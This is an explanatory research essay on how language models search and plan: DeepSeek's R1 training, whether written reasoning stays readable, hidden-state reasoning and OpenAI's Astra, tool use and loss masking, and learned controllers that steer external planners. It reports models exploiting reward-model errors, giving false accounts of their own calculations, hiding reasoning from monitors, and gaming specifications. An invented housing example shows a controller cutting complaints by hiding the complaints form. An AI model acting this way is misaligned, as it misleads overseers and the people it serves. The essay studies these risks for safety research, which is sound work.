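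The tree search had two problems. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and limiting the number of branches could leave the search stuck on mediocre answers. The search also relied on a value network to guide every step, but it was hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning, so repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model as they had in Go.

DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's errors. Process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but the benefit did not justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

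DeepSeek says these failures don't show that the methods can't work, and *DeepSearch* (2025) supports that caution. It built tree search into the training of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported the best average mathematics score for a model of that size.

The method that worked for DeepSeek was simpler. To train a model called R1-Zero, the developers gave it questions with checkable answers and told it to write its reasoning first. The main reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

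A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer, without anyone specifying what it should look like.

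During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had given it a search algorithm to copy.

Outside methods still helped the final model, R1, which solved 79.8% of the same problems in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised this to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90% of the problems. The same voting method raised the score of GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting was a poor substitute for learned reasoning because independent attempts can't build on one another. In the toy model's terms, the outside method and the learned one seem to add to each other more than they duplicate each other.

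### What leading systems use in 2026

General-purpose models now do most of their explicit reasoning in text. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) describes this as the usual method of existing frontier models, which write their ideas in English in a "scratchpad".

Some systems also explore several lines of reasoning at once. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) says that Google's Deep Think mode considers multiple hypotheses in parallel. Google released a newer version in February 2026. This parallel reasoning could be external search, if a hand-written program starts the attempts and chooses among them, or the model could have learned to manage them itself. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* gives 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think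 could also run code, so parallel reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Hand-written search remains useful where a program can check the results, as in AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Leading systems therefore use both hand-written search and learned reasoning in text, but learned reasoning is standard for open-ended questions.

### Search in text and the design principle

The design principle asks for a search that people wrote and can read. Written reasoning meets only the second condition, and only in part.

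| System | Who or what determines the search procedure | What evaluates the options | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | A hand-written program | The language model's ratings | Every proposal and rating |
| Game model with tree search | A hand-written program | The model's learned scores | Every position, move and score |
| Game model writing its own tree | Training on trees built by a program | The model's learned scores | The written tree |
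| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly training on rewards for correct answers | The model's own judgment, some of it written down | The reasoning text |

A developer can broaden a Tree of Thoughts search by increasing the number of options the program keeps. A developer can also adjust the game model's written search, but only because the model learned to follow the settings. R1 itself determines which approaches to try and when to abandon one. A reader can see that it dropped an approach, but the stated reason may not be the actual cause.

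Models can give a false account even of simple calculations. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. A model can therefore learn one way to do something and another way to describe it. Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the finding doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

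Training a model for correct answers may not keep its text readable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained this way, often wrote reasoning that was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep the search readable, as they might with an external planner.

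### Planning within a forward pass

A model that can write out its reasoning may still plan before it writes. The same Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for an unrelated word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, usually changing the earlier words to fit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

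This is strong evidence of look-ahead, and the model represented more than one candidate word before it began the line. The evidence of search is weaker, because the model could have chosen a word because it fit the rhyme and the topic, without comparing the lines that would lead to each candidate.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect plans made in a single pass to be short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a result about choosing the best actions when outcomes are partly random. A computer can solve this problem in a reasonable number of steps, but under widely accepted assumptions, it can't solve it in only a few sequential steps, however many calculations it runs in parallel. A network with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning of this kind in one pass. The result is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't rule out planning one line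 of a poem.

Models are nevertheless getting better at reasoning without written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models better at predicting text before any reasoning training are also better at solving problems without a chain of thought, and that some changes in architecture help too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call their measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve.

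This complicates the argument from incentives. Ordinary improvements in prediction seem to increase what a model's activations can do, even though writing gives the model an easy place to carry out long searches, which should reduce the pressure to fit them into the activations.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing by feeding activations back into themselves in place of words, which is called latent chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, notes that these models are often trained by distillation from written chains of thought. They may then continue the search that was readable in their training data in a form that nobody can read. The survey adds that research into how these models work internally lags well behind the development of new designs.

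A model can do far more hidden computation when it reasons in hidden states instead of text. For example, if a model with 60 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its activations pass through at most 60 layers before it produces a readable token. If the model replaced those tokens with hidden states, a single line of reasoning could pass through as many as 60,000 layers before anything readable appeared.

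In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identified the technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model runs through some of its layers repeatedly. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

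Recurrent depth does not necessarily have the same effect as latent chain of thought, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka questioned whether it has anything to do with hiding reasoning. If the 60-layer model ran all its layers twice before each token, its hidden depth would rise to 120 layers, far short of 60,000. The chief scientist said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests a change of this smaller kind. Even so, OpenAI says in its safety documentation that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

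Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers report the depth of hidden computation by a common standard. A written token would count as a readable break in that computation only if the model first learned to use it by imitating human-readable material such as text or code. Developers also couldn't add new tokens that lack a meaning learned this way, or train the model to use ordinary words as a code for its activations. By this measure, hidden depth has grown slowly in models with public weights.

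Developers can calculate this figure from a model's design and training plan before training. But the measure excludes the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning by design, so R1-Zero's mixture of languages would still count as readable text. A model with a low figure can do only limited sequential reasoning between tokens, but people still have to test whether the tokens show what the model is doing.

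## Whether tool access reduces what language models compute themselves

A language model with a tool can rely on it, ignore it, or work out the answer first and use the tool as a check. Suppose an assistant has to find the shortest round trip through twelve addresses and can call a route optimizer. The optimizer could reduce the model's own computation in three senses:

- **Written reasoning.** The model may write less, because it no longer compares routes in its text.
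- **Computation within a forward pass.** The model's activations may contain less information about good routes while it writes the call.
- **Ability in the weights.** A model that trained with the optimizer may be worse at finding routes alone than one that trained without it.

The safety argument concerns the abilities stored in a model's weights and the computation in its activations, but most experiments measure how much text it writes. A model can write less and still keep its full route-finding ability in its weights, and it may have already computed the answer in its activations before it writes a short tool call.

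### Written reasoning

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a puzzle that can be made longer while each step stays simple. A hidden formula turns a row of bits into a single bit. Each term of the formula depends on three of twelve variables and outputs 1 only if all three are on. A separate switch in each row determines whether the term counts. The result is 1 if an odd number of the terms that count output 1, and 0 otherwise. The model sees the first terms and 32 example rows with their results, and has to name the three variables in the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

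The model can solve the puzzle by working out what the known terms contribute to each row and canceling that from the result. The remainder is the next term's output. Wherever the remainder is 1, the three missing variables must all be on, so the model keeps only the variables that are on in every such row. A longer formula adds more terms to cancel but doesn't require more examples.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the ability to run code.

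| Known terms | Sol without code | Opus without code | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Sol's last result leaves out four requests that ended in server errors.

The researchers also took the tool away partway through. Two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, first solved a puzzle with 31 known terms by running code. The researchers then disabled code execution, left the successful program and its output in the conversation, and gave the models the next step. After up to three revisions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0%, and the larger model's stayed at 0.4%.

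Access to a correct program didn't help, because the models couldn't reliably execute it themselves. This doesn't mean that using the tool had weakened them, since the experiment involved no training and both models were already close to guessing at this length when they had never had the tool.

Running code raised total token use by up to about 35% for the 4-billion-parameter models, which often needed several calls, but frequently lowered it for the 30-billion-parameter models. These totals include the earlier text that a model rereads at each call, so the amount of new reasoning the models wrote fell by more than the totals suggest.

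In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of writing a program and running it. They gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including hard optimization problems that usually require search. Accuracy was 17.2% when the models reasoned in words and 17.4% when they wrote a program and simulated it in text. It rose to 48.8% when a computer ran the same program. In 33.1% of cases, only the computer's run gave the right answer, while in 1.6% only the model's simulation did. The computer therefore mostly did work that these models could not do reliably, so it had little successful reasoning to replace.

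*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* gives a formal argument that tools make some strategies practical within a limited number of tokens. A program that checks a million cases may take five lines, but a model that wrote out every case would run out of tokens.

Tools overlap more with the model's own reasoning on easier problems. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that many apparent gains from tools came on problems the model could already solve with a chain of thought. On such problems, errors in formatting calls and following the tool's protocol can outweigh the benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a large Qwen3 model that used Python to verify reasoning it had already done, so the call added computation without removing any.

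Tools can also make the written reasoning worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested models on 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. Access to code raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but models without code won side-by-side comparisons of reasoning up to 41.5% more often. Reasoning became less coherent as models made more tool calls, and errors shifted from arithmetic to logic and unjustified assumptions.

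This makes oversight harder. A log of tool calls shows exactly what the code computed, but the reader also needs to know why that computation answers the question, and that justification deteriorated.

### What a model may know before it makes a call

Tool access can change what a model's layers represent, but it doesn't change the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass, because each token still goes through the same layers. Before calling a route optimizer, a model might represent only the addresses and the format of the call, or it might also represent a likely first stop.

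Some indirect evidence could come from problems on which a tool is available but the model never calls it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) proposes a way to count these in models that can crop and zoom into images. It compares each model's answers with and without access to the tool, and divides the changes into four groups:

| | The model calls the tool | The tool is available but the model doesn't call it |
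|---|---|---|
| Wrong without access, right with it | The call may have helped | Access alone may have helped |
| Right without access, wrong with it | The call may have done harm | Access alone may have done harm |

The right-hand column matters here because the tool returned nothing that could explain the change. A large, repeatable effect there would suggest that merely offering a tool alters the model's own processing, provided random variation between answers is ruled out. It wouldn't identify which computation changed.

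Researchers could test this more directly by training a probe to predict what the tool will return from the model's activations just before it writes a call. They would then give the model the same problems without the tool and compare the probe's accuracy. If the accuracy were the same in both conditions, the tool would probably not have displaced the model's own computation. Lower accuracy when the tool was available would suggest that the model computes less of the result itself when it has the tool.

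The researchers would also have to train a second probe on a network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela, because a probe can sometimes solve an easy problem by itself from the information in the activations. They would need to intervene on the activations too, because a model can represent an answer without using it.

A model might remember a common route or estimate it from a simple pattern, so even a successful probe would not establish search. Evidence of search would include representations of several routes, where changing the estimated length of one affects which route the model prefers. In *The Depth Ceiling*, models traced only three to seven steps of a path in a single pass, so researchers should expect at most fragments of a twelve-stop route. Such fragments may remain useful even when a tool is available, just as a model that can write freely still plans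 its rhymes within a forward pass.

Koplow's and Tong's groups measured only what the models wrote, so their results do not show whether access to code changed what the models computed within each forward pass.

### What the training loss rewards

The effect of tool access on the weights depends heavily on whether developers count the tool's output tokens in the training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the loss for each token counted is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

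Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, left them out. They trained models to look up facts in a database, using the loss

L = −Σ m·log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the text. For the values that the database returned, and for the marker that closes a lookup, m is 0. For every other token it is 1. Leaving tokens out in this way is called loss masking.

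A training sentence might read: "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769." The model has to learn to write the query before the arrow, but it isn't penalized for failing to predict the date that the database returns. The training loss does include the date after the brackets, which the model can copy from the database's answer.

Suppose the date is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 1% before the lookup and 99% afterwards. With natural logarithms, the date inside the brackets would add 4.6 to the loss if it were counted, while the copy adds only 0.01. Training on both would push the model to store Napoleon's birthday in its weights. If the first date is masked, storing the birthday barely reduces the loss.

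If the plan returned by a planner is included in the loss, the model is also trained to predict the result of a search before seeing it, much as AlphaZero's policy network is. Excluding the plan from the loss is similar to deleting the policy term from AlphaZero's loss.

Distillation can restore the pressure on a model to compute answers itself. A developer might collect successful runs with the planner, delete the planner calls and train a model on only the questions and final answers. That model has no planner output to copy, so it has to produce the answers some other way. Developers have a reason to do this, because a model that answers without calling a tool is faster and cheaper to run.

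Even with masking, the model is trained on when to call the planner and what to request. If roughly predicting the result helps it write better requests, training still rewards that prediction.

### Facts kept outside the weights

Research on factual knowledge gives the clearest evidence that access to an external resource can reduce what training stores in the weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers that had to memorize facts with others that could query a database.

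The lower bound on the number of parameters needed to memorize facts comes from a counting argument. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible states, and it needs a different state for every possible set of facts. In the experiments, each invented person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four takes about 31 bits, or an average of 7.8 bits per fact. If a parameter stores about 2 bits, as earlier experiments suggested, the model needs at least 3.9 parameters per fact.

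To recall 95% of the facts, the trained models needed about 8.1 more parameters for each additional fact. Models with the database showed similar growth at first, but needed no more parameters beyond about 1,000 facts. They had learned a general method of writing queries, which works for any number of people.

Below that threshold, the models with a database still memorized the facts. When the researchers gave them new databases, they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. The tool was available throughout training, but with so few facts, the models evidently gained too little from learning to use it properly. A developer can't assume that a model will leave work to a tool just because the tool could do it.

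Zhao's group tested the idea on real text. They used a language model to mark facts throughout a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens and moved 54.6 million of these facts into a database. They trained models from scratch with the masked loss and compared them with standard models trained on the same corpus without lookups. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, they also switched the database off after training. The results below are for models with 382 million parameters.

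| Model | Claims in short biographies that a trusted source supports | Short factual statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained with the database, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Trained with the database, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

With the database off, the model's completion rate on the statements was 13.5 percentage points lower than the standard model's. This suggests that it had stored fewer facts, although losing a resource it was trained to use may also have disrupted it. The biographies are a weaker test, because the standard model got so few claims right that the model without its database could not score much lower.

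A separate comparison supports the masking explanation. When the researchers trained the model on invented facts with an ordinary loss, it quickly became better at predicting the database's answers, but with masking, its loss on those answers stayed high. However, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remained in the weights. Some of the statements may also be easy to guess from context.

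The models trained with the database did about as well as standard models on five tests of language understanding. Offloading facts therefore didn't cause a general loss of ability, at least in small models.

By contrast, Odonnat's slides *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) report that fine-tuning finished models with up to 8 billion parameters to query a database changed their word predictions little. Fine-tuning them to memorize the same facts changed the predictions more and lowered scores on a test of everyday reasoning. The smaller change is good for performance, but it also suggests that adding a tool late leaves most existing abilities in the network. The toy model predicts the same when developers attach a planner to a finished network.

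### Training that discourages tool calls

Tool calls take time and money, so some developers train models to make fewer of them. Fang and Sun (2026) did this in *AdaTIR* with Qwen2.5 models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models on examples of mathematical reasoning with Python, then applied reinforcement learning with the group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1, again with 16 attempts at each problem.

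AdaTIR penalizes tool calls only when the answer is correct and more than 20% of the attempts at that problem succeeded. The training algorithm limits the penalty so that correctness matters more than tool use. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, a correct attempt scores about 0.58 before the adjustment for tool use. Ignoring a small constant in the formula, the adjustment can raise this to 1.09 or lower it to 0.06. A correct answer with many calls still gets a positive score, but training reinforces one with few calls much more strongly.

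The comparison model had the same starting point and the same training with tools, but no penalty for calling them. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter versions when both could use Python:

| Test | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with AdaTIR | Calls per problem without the penalty | Calls per problem with AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
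| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| AMC 2023 (an easier competition) | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Fang and Sun then refused every tool call. AdaTIR scored 4.8 percentage points higher than the comparison model on AIME 2024 under this condition. They interpret the result as "reasoning internalization", meaning that AdaTIR had moved some of what it did with tools into its own parameters.

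The result fits that interpretation but doesn't establish it. When a model tried to call Python in the no-tool test, it received a message that the code had not run and to continue reasoning. The comparison model had learned to make about two calls per AIME problem, so it may have lost accuracy because the refusals interrupted its usual method. AdaTIR may have been better prepared to continue without the tool. The improvement could also be entirely in the written reasoning, with no new search in the activations.

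The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training with tools reduces ability, because the main comparison doesn't include a model that went through the same reinforcement learning without tools. The 4.8 points are the difference between two ways of training with tools.

AdaTIR still matters for the design principle because it shows how the incentive can reverse. When calls to a reliable tool carry no penalty, training may give a model no incentive to do the same work itself. Penalizing each call restores that incentive. Developers who want search to stay outside the network would therefore need to avoid penalizing planner calls in this way, even if the penalty makes the system cheaper to run.

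### From facts and arithmetic to search

Loss masking applies directly to search, because a developer can mask a planner's output as easily as a database's, which removes the direct reward for predicting it. The argument about storage applies to search much less well.

A model needs more weights to store a longer list of arbitrary facts, so if the list is long enough, the model must use a database or forget some of the facts. A search procedure doesn't need more weights to produce more answers, as the maze example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates. Odonnat reports that models need fewer parameters to memorize facts that depend on one another, and a procedure that generates all the answers is an extreme case of such dependence. A planner may therefore save few weights, although it can save a lot of computation when the model runs.

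AdaTIR's results may show the same difference. The penalty cut Python calls on GSM8K by 97.6%. When Fang and Sun applied it to a model that answers factual questions with a search engine, searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. They suggest these questions depend more on outside knowledge, but note that they stopped this training early, before the penalty had its full effect.

Arithmetic is also a poor substitute for search because a program that multiplies two numbers follows fixed steps to one answer, without weighing alternatives. Most of the work in Koplow's puzzle is like this. Some of Tong's optimization tasks are closer to search, but the models in those experiments received no training, so the results don't show how tool access would have affected the weights.

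Ordinary training text is probably the largest obstacle. Zhao's group could mark facts throughout Wikipedia because a birth date is easy to recognize and replace with a lookup. Text is also full of unlabeled results of human search, such as chess moves, lines of proofs and negotiators' offers. A developer could insert planner calls into chess records, but no existing planner could replace a negotiator. Masking a planner's output later in training does not reduce the pressure to search that may come from predicting people, as Hubinger and colleagues argued.

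None of these research groups measured internal search in models trained with and without a planner. Researchers could do so by adapting the three-way comparison proposed for the DRC network to small language models. The models would train from scratch on route puzzles, so they could not have learned to search from other text. Of the two models with a planner, one would train with the planner's outputs masked from the loss, and the other would train to predict them.

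## External planners and tools as amplifiers of a learned controller's goals

When a network calls an external planner, the planner searches for a plan, but the network still sets the goal. Even if developers kept all search out of the network, a wrong goal in it could direct the planner's search.

### One solver, two controllers

In an invented example, a housing association has 100 hours of staff time a week. A language model, acting as the controller, reads messages from tenants and asks a scheduling solver to plan the next week. Each hour can go to one of three kinds of work:

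| Use of an hour | Problems solved | Complaints prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that tenants have asked for | 1 | 1 |
| Replacing dead smoke alarms that tenants haven't noticed | 2 | 0 |
| Phone calls to reassure tenants | 0 | 3 |

If the staff did nothing, the association would receive 400 complaints a week. Under the current schedule, the staff spend every hour on requested repairs, which solves 100 problems and leaves 300 complaints.

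One controller uses the solver to find the schedule that solves the most problems, and the other uses it to find the schedule with the fewest complaints. A controller could easily learn the second goal by accident, because as long as the staff only make repairs, each problem they solve also prevents a complaint, and both goals earn the same reward.

Here the strength of the solver is the number of hours it can rearrange before the schedule is due:

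| Hours the solver can rearrange | Problems solved, first controller | Problems solved, second controller | Complaints, first controller | Complaints, second controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 310 | 280 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 400 | 100 |

When ten hours can be rearranged, the number of problems solved under the two controllers differs by 20. When all 100 hours can be rearranged, it differs by 200, and the second controller's staff spend the whole week on the phone. The solver follows both controllers' requests perfectly. A manager who judged the association by its complaints would prefer the second controller, because complaints rise to 400 under the first.

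### The decisions left to the controller

The choice of goal is the controller's easiest decision to check, because the goal appears in the request to the solver. The missing van condition in the delivery example was a slip in one request, but the second controller makes the same substitution every week, and that substitution does more harm as the solver improves.

The controller also chooses which tool to use. If it can edit the association's website as well as call the solver, it could reduce complaints by moving the complaints form to a page that few tenants visit. The solver's records would show nothing unusual, because the controller didn't use the solver to move the form.

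Then the controller chooses which result to accept. It could request ten schedules that each solve many problems and pick the one with the fewest complaints. Anyone reading the request would find the right goal in it, because the wrong one enters only when the controller chooses among the schedules. A controller that keeps changing its request and comparing the results is running a learned search of its own, with the human-written solver as one step.

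Finally, the controller decides when to stop. The goal "as few complaints as possible" has no natural end point, so even at 100 complaints the second controller has a reason to try another request or another tool. People can decide when it stops instead, for example by allowing one request a week and requiring a manager to approve the schedule.

### Learned control and learned search

A controller can make all these decisions without searching. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski distinguishes control from selection in *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper on learned optimizers. A selection process can try many options and get a score for each, but it is judged only on its final choice. A control process acts in the world and has only one path through it, so every action affects the result. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust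 its course. A thermostat is a simpler case, because it corrects the temperature without comparing plans.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control. Demski thought this was not obviously the right choice, because it excludes powerful systems such as plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no explicit target that anyone can identify. Observers can find the options and the scoring rule in a selection process, but a control process may have no separate part that contains the goal, so they may have to infer it from behavior. Mikulik saw a benefit in knowing which part of a hand-written search supplies the objective, but that benefit may apply only to the solver, and not to the learned controller.

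The second controller could be as simple as a thermostat. If complaints rose last week, it has the solver find a schedule with fewer, but it never compares two schedules itself. Demski notes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programs do. An external solver provides that search to a simple learned controller. Together, the network and solver would meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer, with the objective of minimizing complaints, although the network alone would not.

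Keeping search out of a network is no reason to expect that the network won't learn control. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* limits its conclusion to search and allows that training could still favor programs that perform control, including hierarchical control.

Demski suggests that learned control might cause severe misalignment, but not through an explicitly planned betrayal, and adds that nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident. An external planner could supply the foresight such a betrayal requires, but only if the controller queried the planner and the planner could model the people involved. A general planner might be able to plan a deception, unlike a scheduling solver that models only staff hours.

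### Misdirected behavior without internal search

Matthew Barnett, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* that fixed rules can be enough to cause harm. Barnett's hypothetical example works like the red-door maze, but without search. An agent that lands a spacecraft sees only red landing pads in training, so it learns fixed rules for steering towards red ground. When it encounters a blue pad and a red crater, it lands skilfully in the crater.

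Barnett points out that calling this agent mistaken is misleading, since it located the red ground correctly. Learning more about the world would not necessarily correct it. This suggests a rough test. If a system keeps behaving wrongly after it gets accurate information, the cause is probably a wrong goal rather than a mistake. By this test, the second controller has a wrong goal, because it still schedules phone calls when told exactly how many smoke alarms are dead.

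Barnett then imagines a more capable agent with the same structure. Its rules call subroutines that can prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines search, and they do it correctly. The fault is in the rules that determine when to call them and for what purpose.

In the comments, Hubinger replied that this is still optimization, with an objective that the rules select. He found a fixed list of rules fairly easy to interpret and expected dangerous levels of ability to come from search. He was more worried about an objective that changes in response to the agent's own optimization. Barnett answered that people can describe any program, even a calculator, as maximizing something, and that a method for finding a well-defined objective would fail on an agent made of complicated nested rules.

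The housing example partly supports both Hubinger and Barnett. The second controller does little damage without a strong solver, as Hubinger would expect, but inspecting the solver would reveal no fault, which is Barnett's point. Hubinger's worry about feedback also applies, because the controller's own choices gradually change which tenants count. Tenants who never get a repair may give up complaining, and the controller then has even less reason to schedule one.

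### Why tools become agents

The association could use the system only for advice, with people approving and carrying out every action. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, calls such a system a Tool AI, as opposed to an Agent AI, which acts by itself. "Tool" here means the whole AI system, including the controller, not a program that the controller calls.

Gwern argues that Tool AIs will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn. In the housing example, a schedule that a manager approves every Monday can't respond to a pipe that bursts on Tuesday. An agent that reschedules every hour can send someone within the hour and adjust its next request based on the result. An association that competes for contracts therefore has a reason to remove the manager's approval step. Removing it makes the first controller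 more useful, but also lets the second react to complaints every hour with nobody checking.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a tool would recommend. The best plan for a goal uses the available resources as effectively as possible, and one of those resources is the AI itself. A Tool AI that looks for the best plan may therefore propose one in which it acts as an agent, but only if it can represent such a plan. The scheduling solver can only move hours between repairs, alarms and calls, so it cannot propose letting the system run itself. A language model could easily suggest this if a manager asked it for the best way to run the association.

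One reply to this debate is that tools and agents specialize instead of competing. On this view, most of the intelligence comes from very large models that learn to predict fixed data, and a fairly thin agent layer directs them. That may be right, but in the housing example, too, a thin controller directs a strong tool. Improving the tool helps whichever controller calls it, so when developers make a planner safer to use by making it more reliable, they also make it more effective for a controller with a wrong goal.

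### Readable goals and narrow tools

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more optimistic in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent repeatedly calls a language model for mental tasks such as planning, and stores its goals in ordinary language that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires, so people can predict them the way they predict one another.

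This works well in the housing example if the stored goal is accurate. Suppose the second controller's file contains the goal "keep complaints low" and the belief "phone calls prevent three complaints an hour". A manager who reads both lines can predict next week's schedule without looking at the solver, and can replace the goal with "solve as many problems as possible". Nobody can make such a simple correction to a goal in a network's weights.

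It works less well if the file contains "give tenants a good service" and the language model has learned to measure good service by complaints. The written goal is then correct, and the model introduces the wrong one when it turns the written goal into a request. The manager can still catch this by comparing the request with the file, much as a reader of PDDL could catch the missing van condition. But the comparison doesn't show how the model chooses among several schedules or uses a different tool.

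A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version raised a concern about the security of the underlying model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on a somewhat similar design, worried about attacks on its underlying model and proposed defenses that had significant drawbacks. The commenter saw no similar discussion for language agents. In the housing example, an attack could change the requests that the model writes without changing the stored goal.

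A goal that people can edit is also easier to misuse. A contractor whose bonus depends on complaints could edit the first controller's file to turn it into the second. The philosopher Yum has argued that, for this reason, making AI systems do what their users want may increase overall risk. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was about a narrower danger, that of people losing control of an AI system.

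The other defense is to limit the tool. If the association removes phone calls from the solver's options, the second controller's best option is to spend all 100 hours on requested repairs. It then solves 100 problems however strong the solver is, instead of none, so it can no longer make the service worse than it was at the start. The first controller still reaches 200, so a stronger solver still widens the gap, but only by improving the first controller's results.

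A weaker restriction, which allows calls but reserves at least 40 hours for repairs, gives less protection. Under it, the second controller solves 40 problems and the first solves 160. Both restrictions also depend on the solver being the controller's only way to act. If the controller can send emails, it can reassure tenants without using any staff time, and the limits on the solver do not prevent this.

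### How current agents behave

Researchers have evidence that training can teach models to pursue a measure instead of what people intended. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model can score highly by doing something its designers did not intend. Five of them involve no programming. Every model they tested did this at a notable rate in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often.

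Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the behavior substantially more common. Random mistakes rarely raise a score, so this increase suggests that training strengthened a tendency to pursue the score. We can't tell from this whether the models represent the score as a goal, and some may have misread what the task allowed. A larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect, which suggests that what the models learned to aim for mattered more than how long they reasoned.

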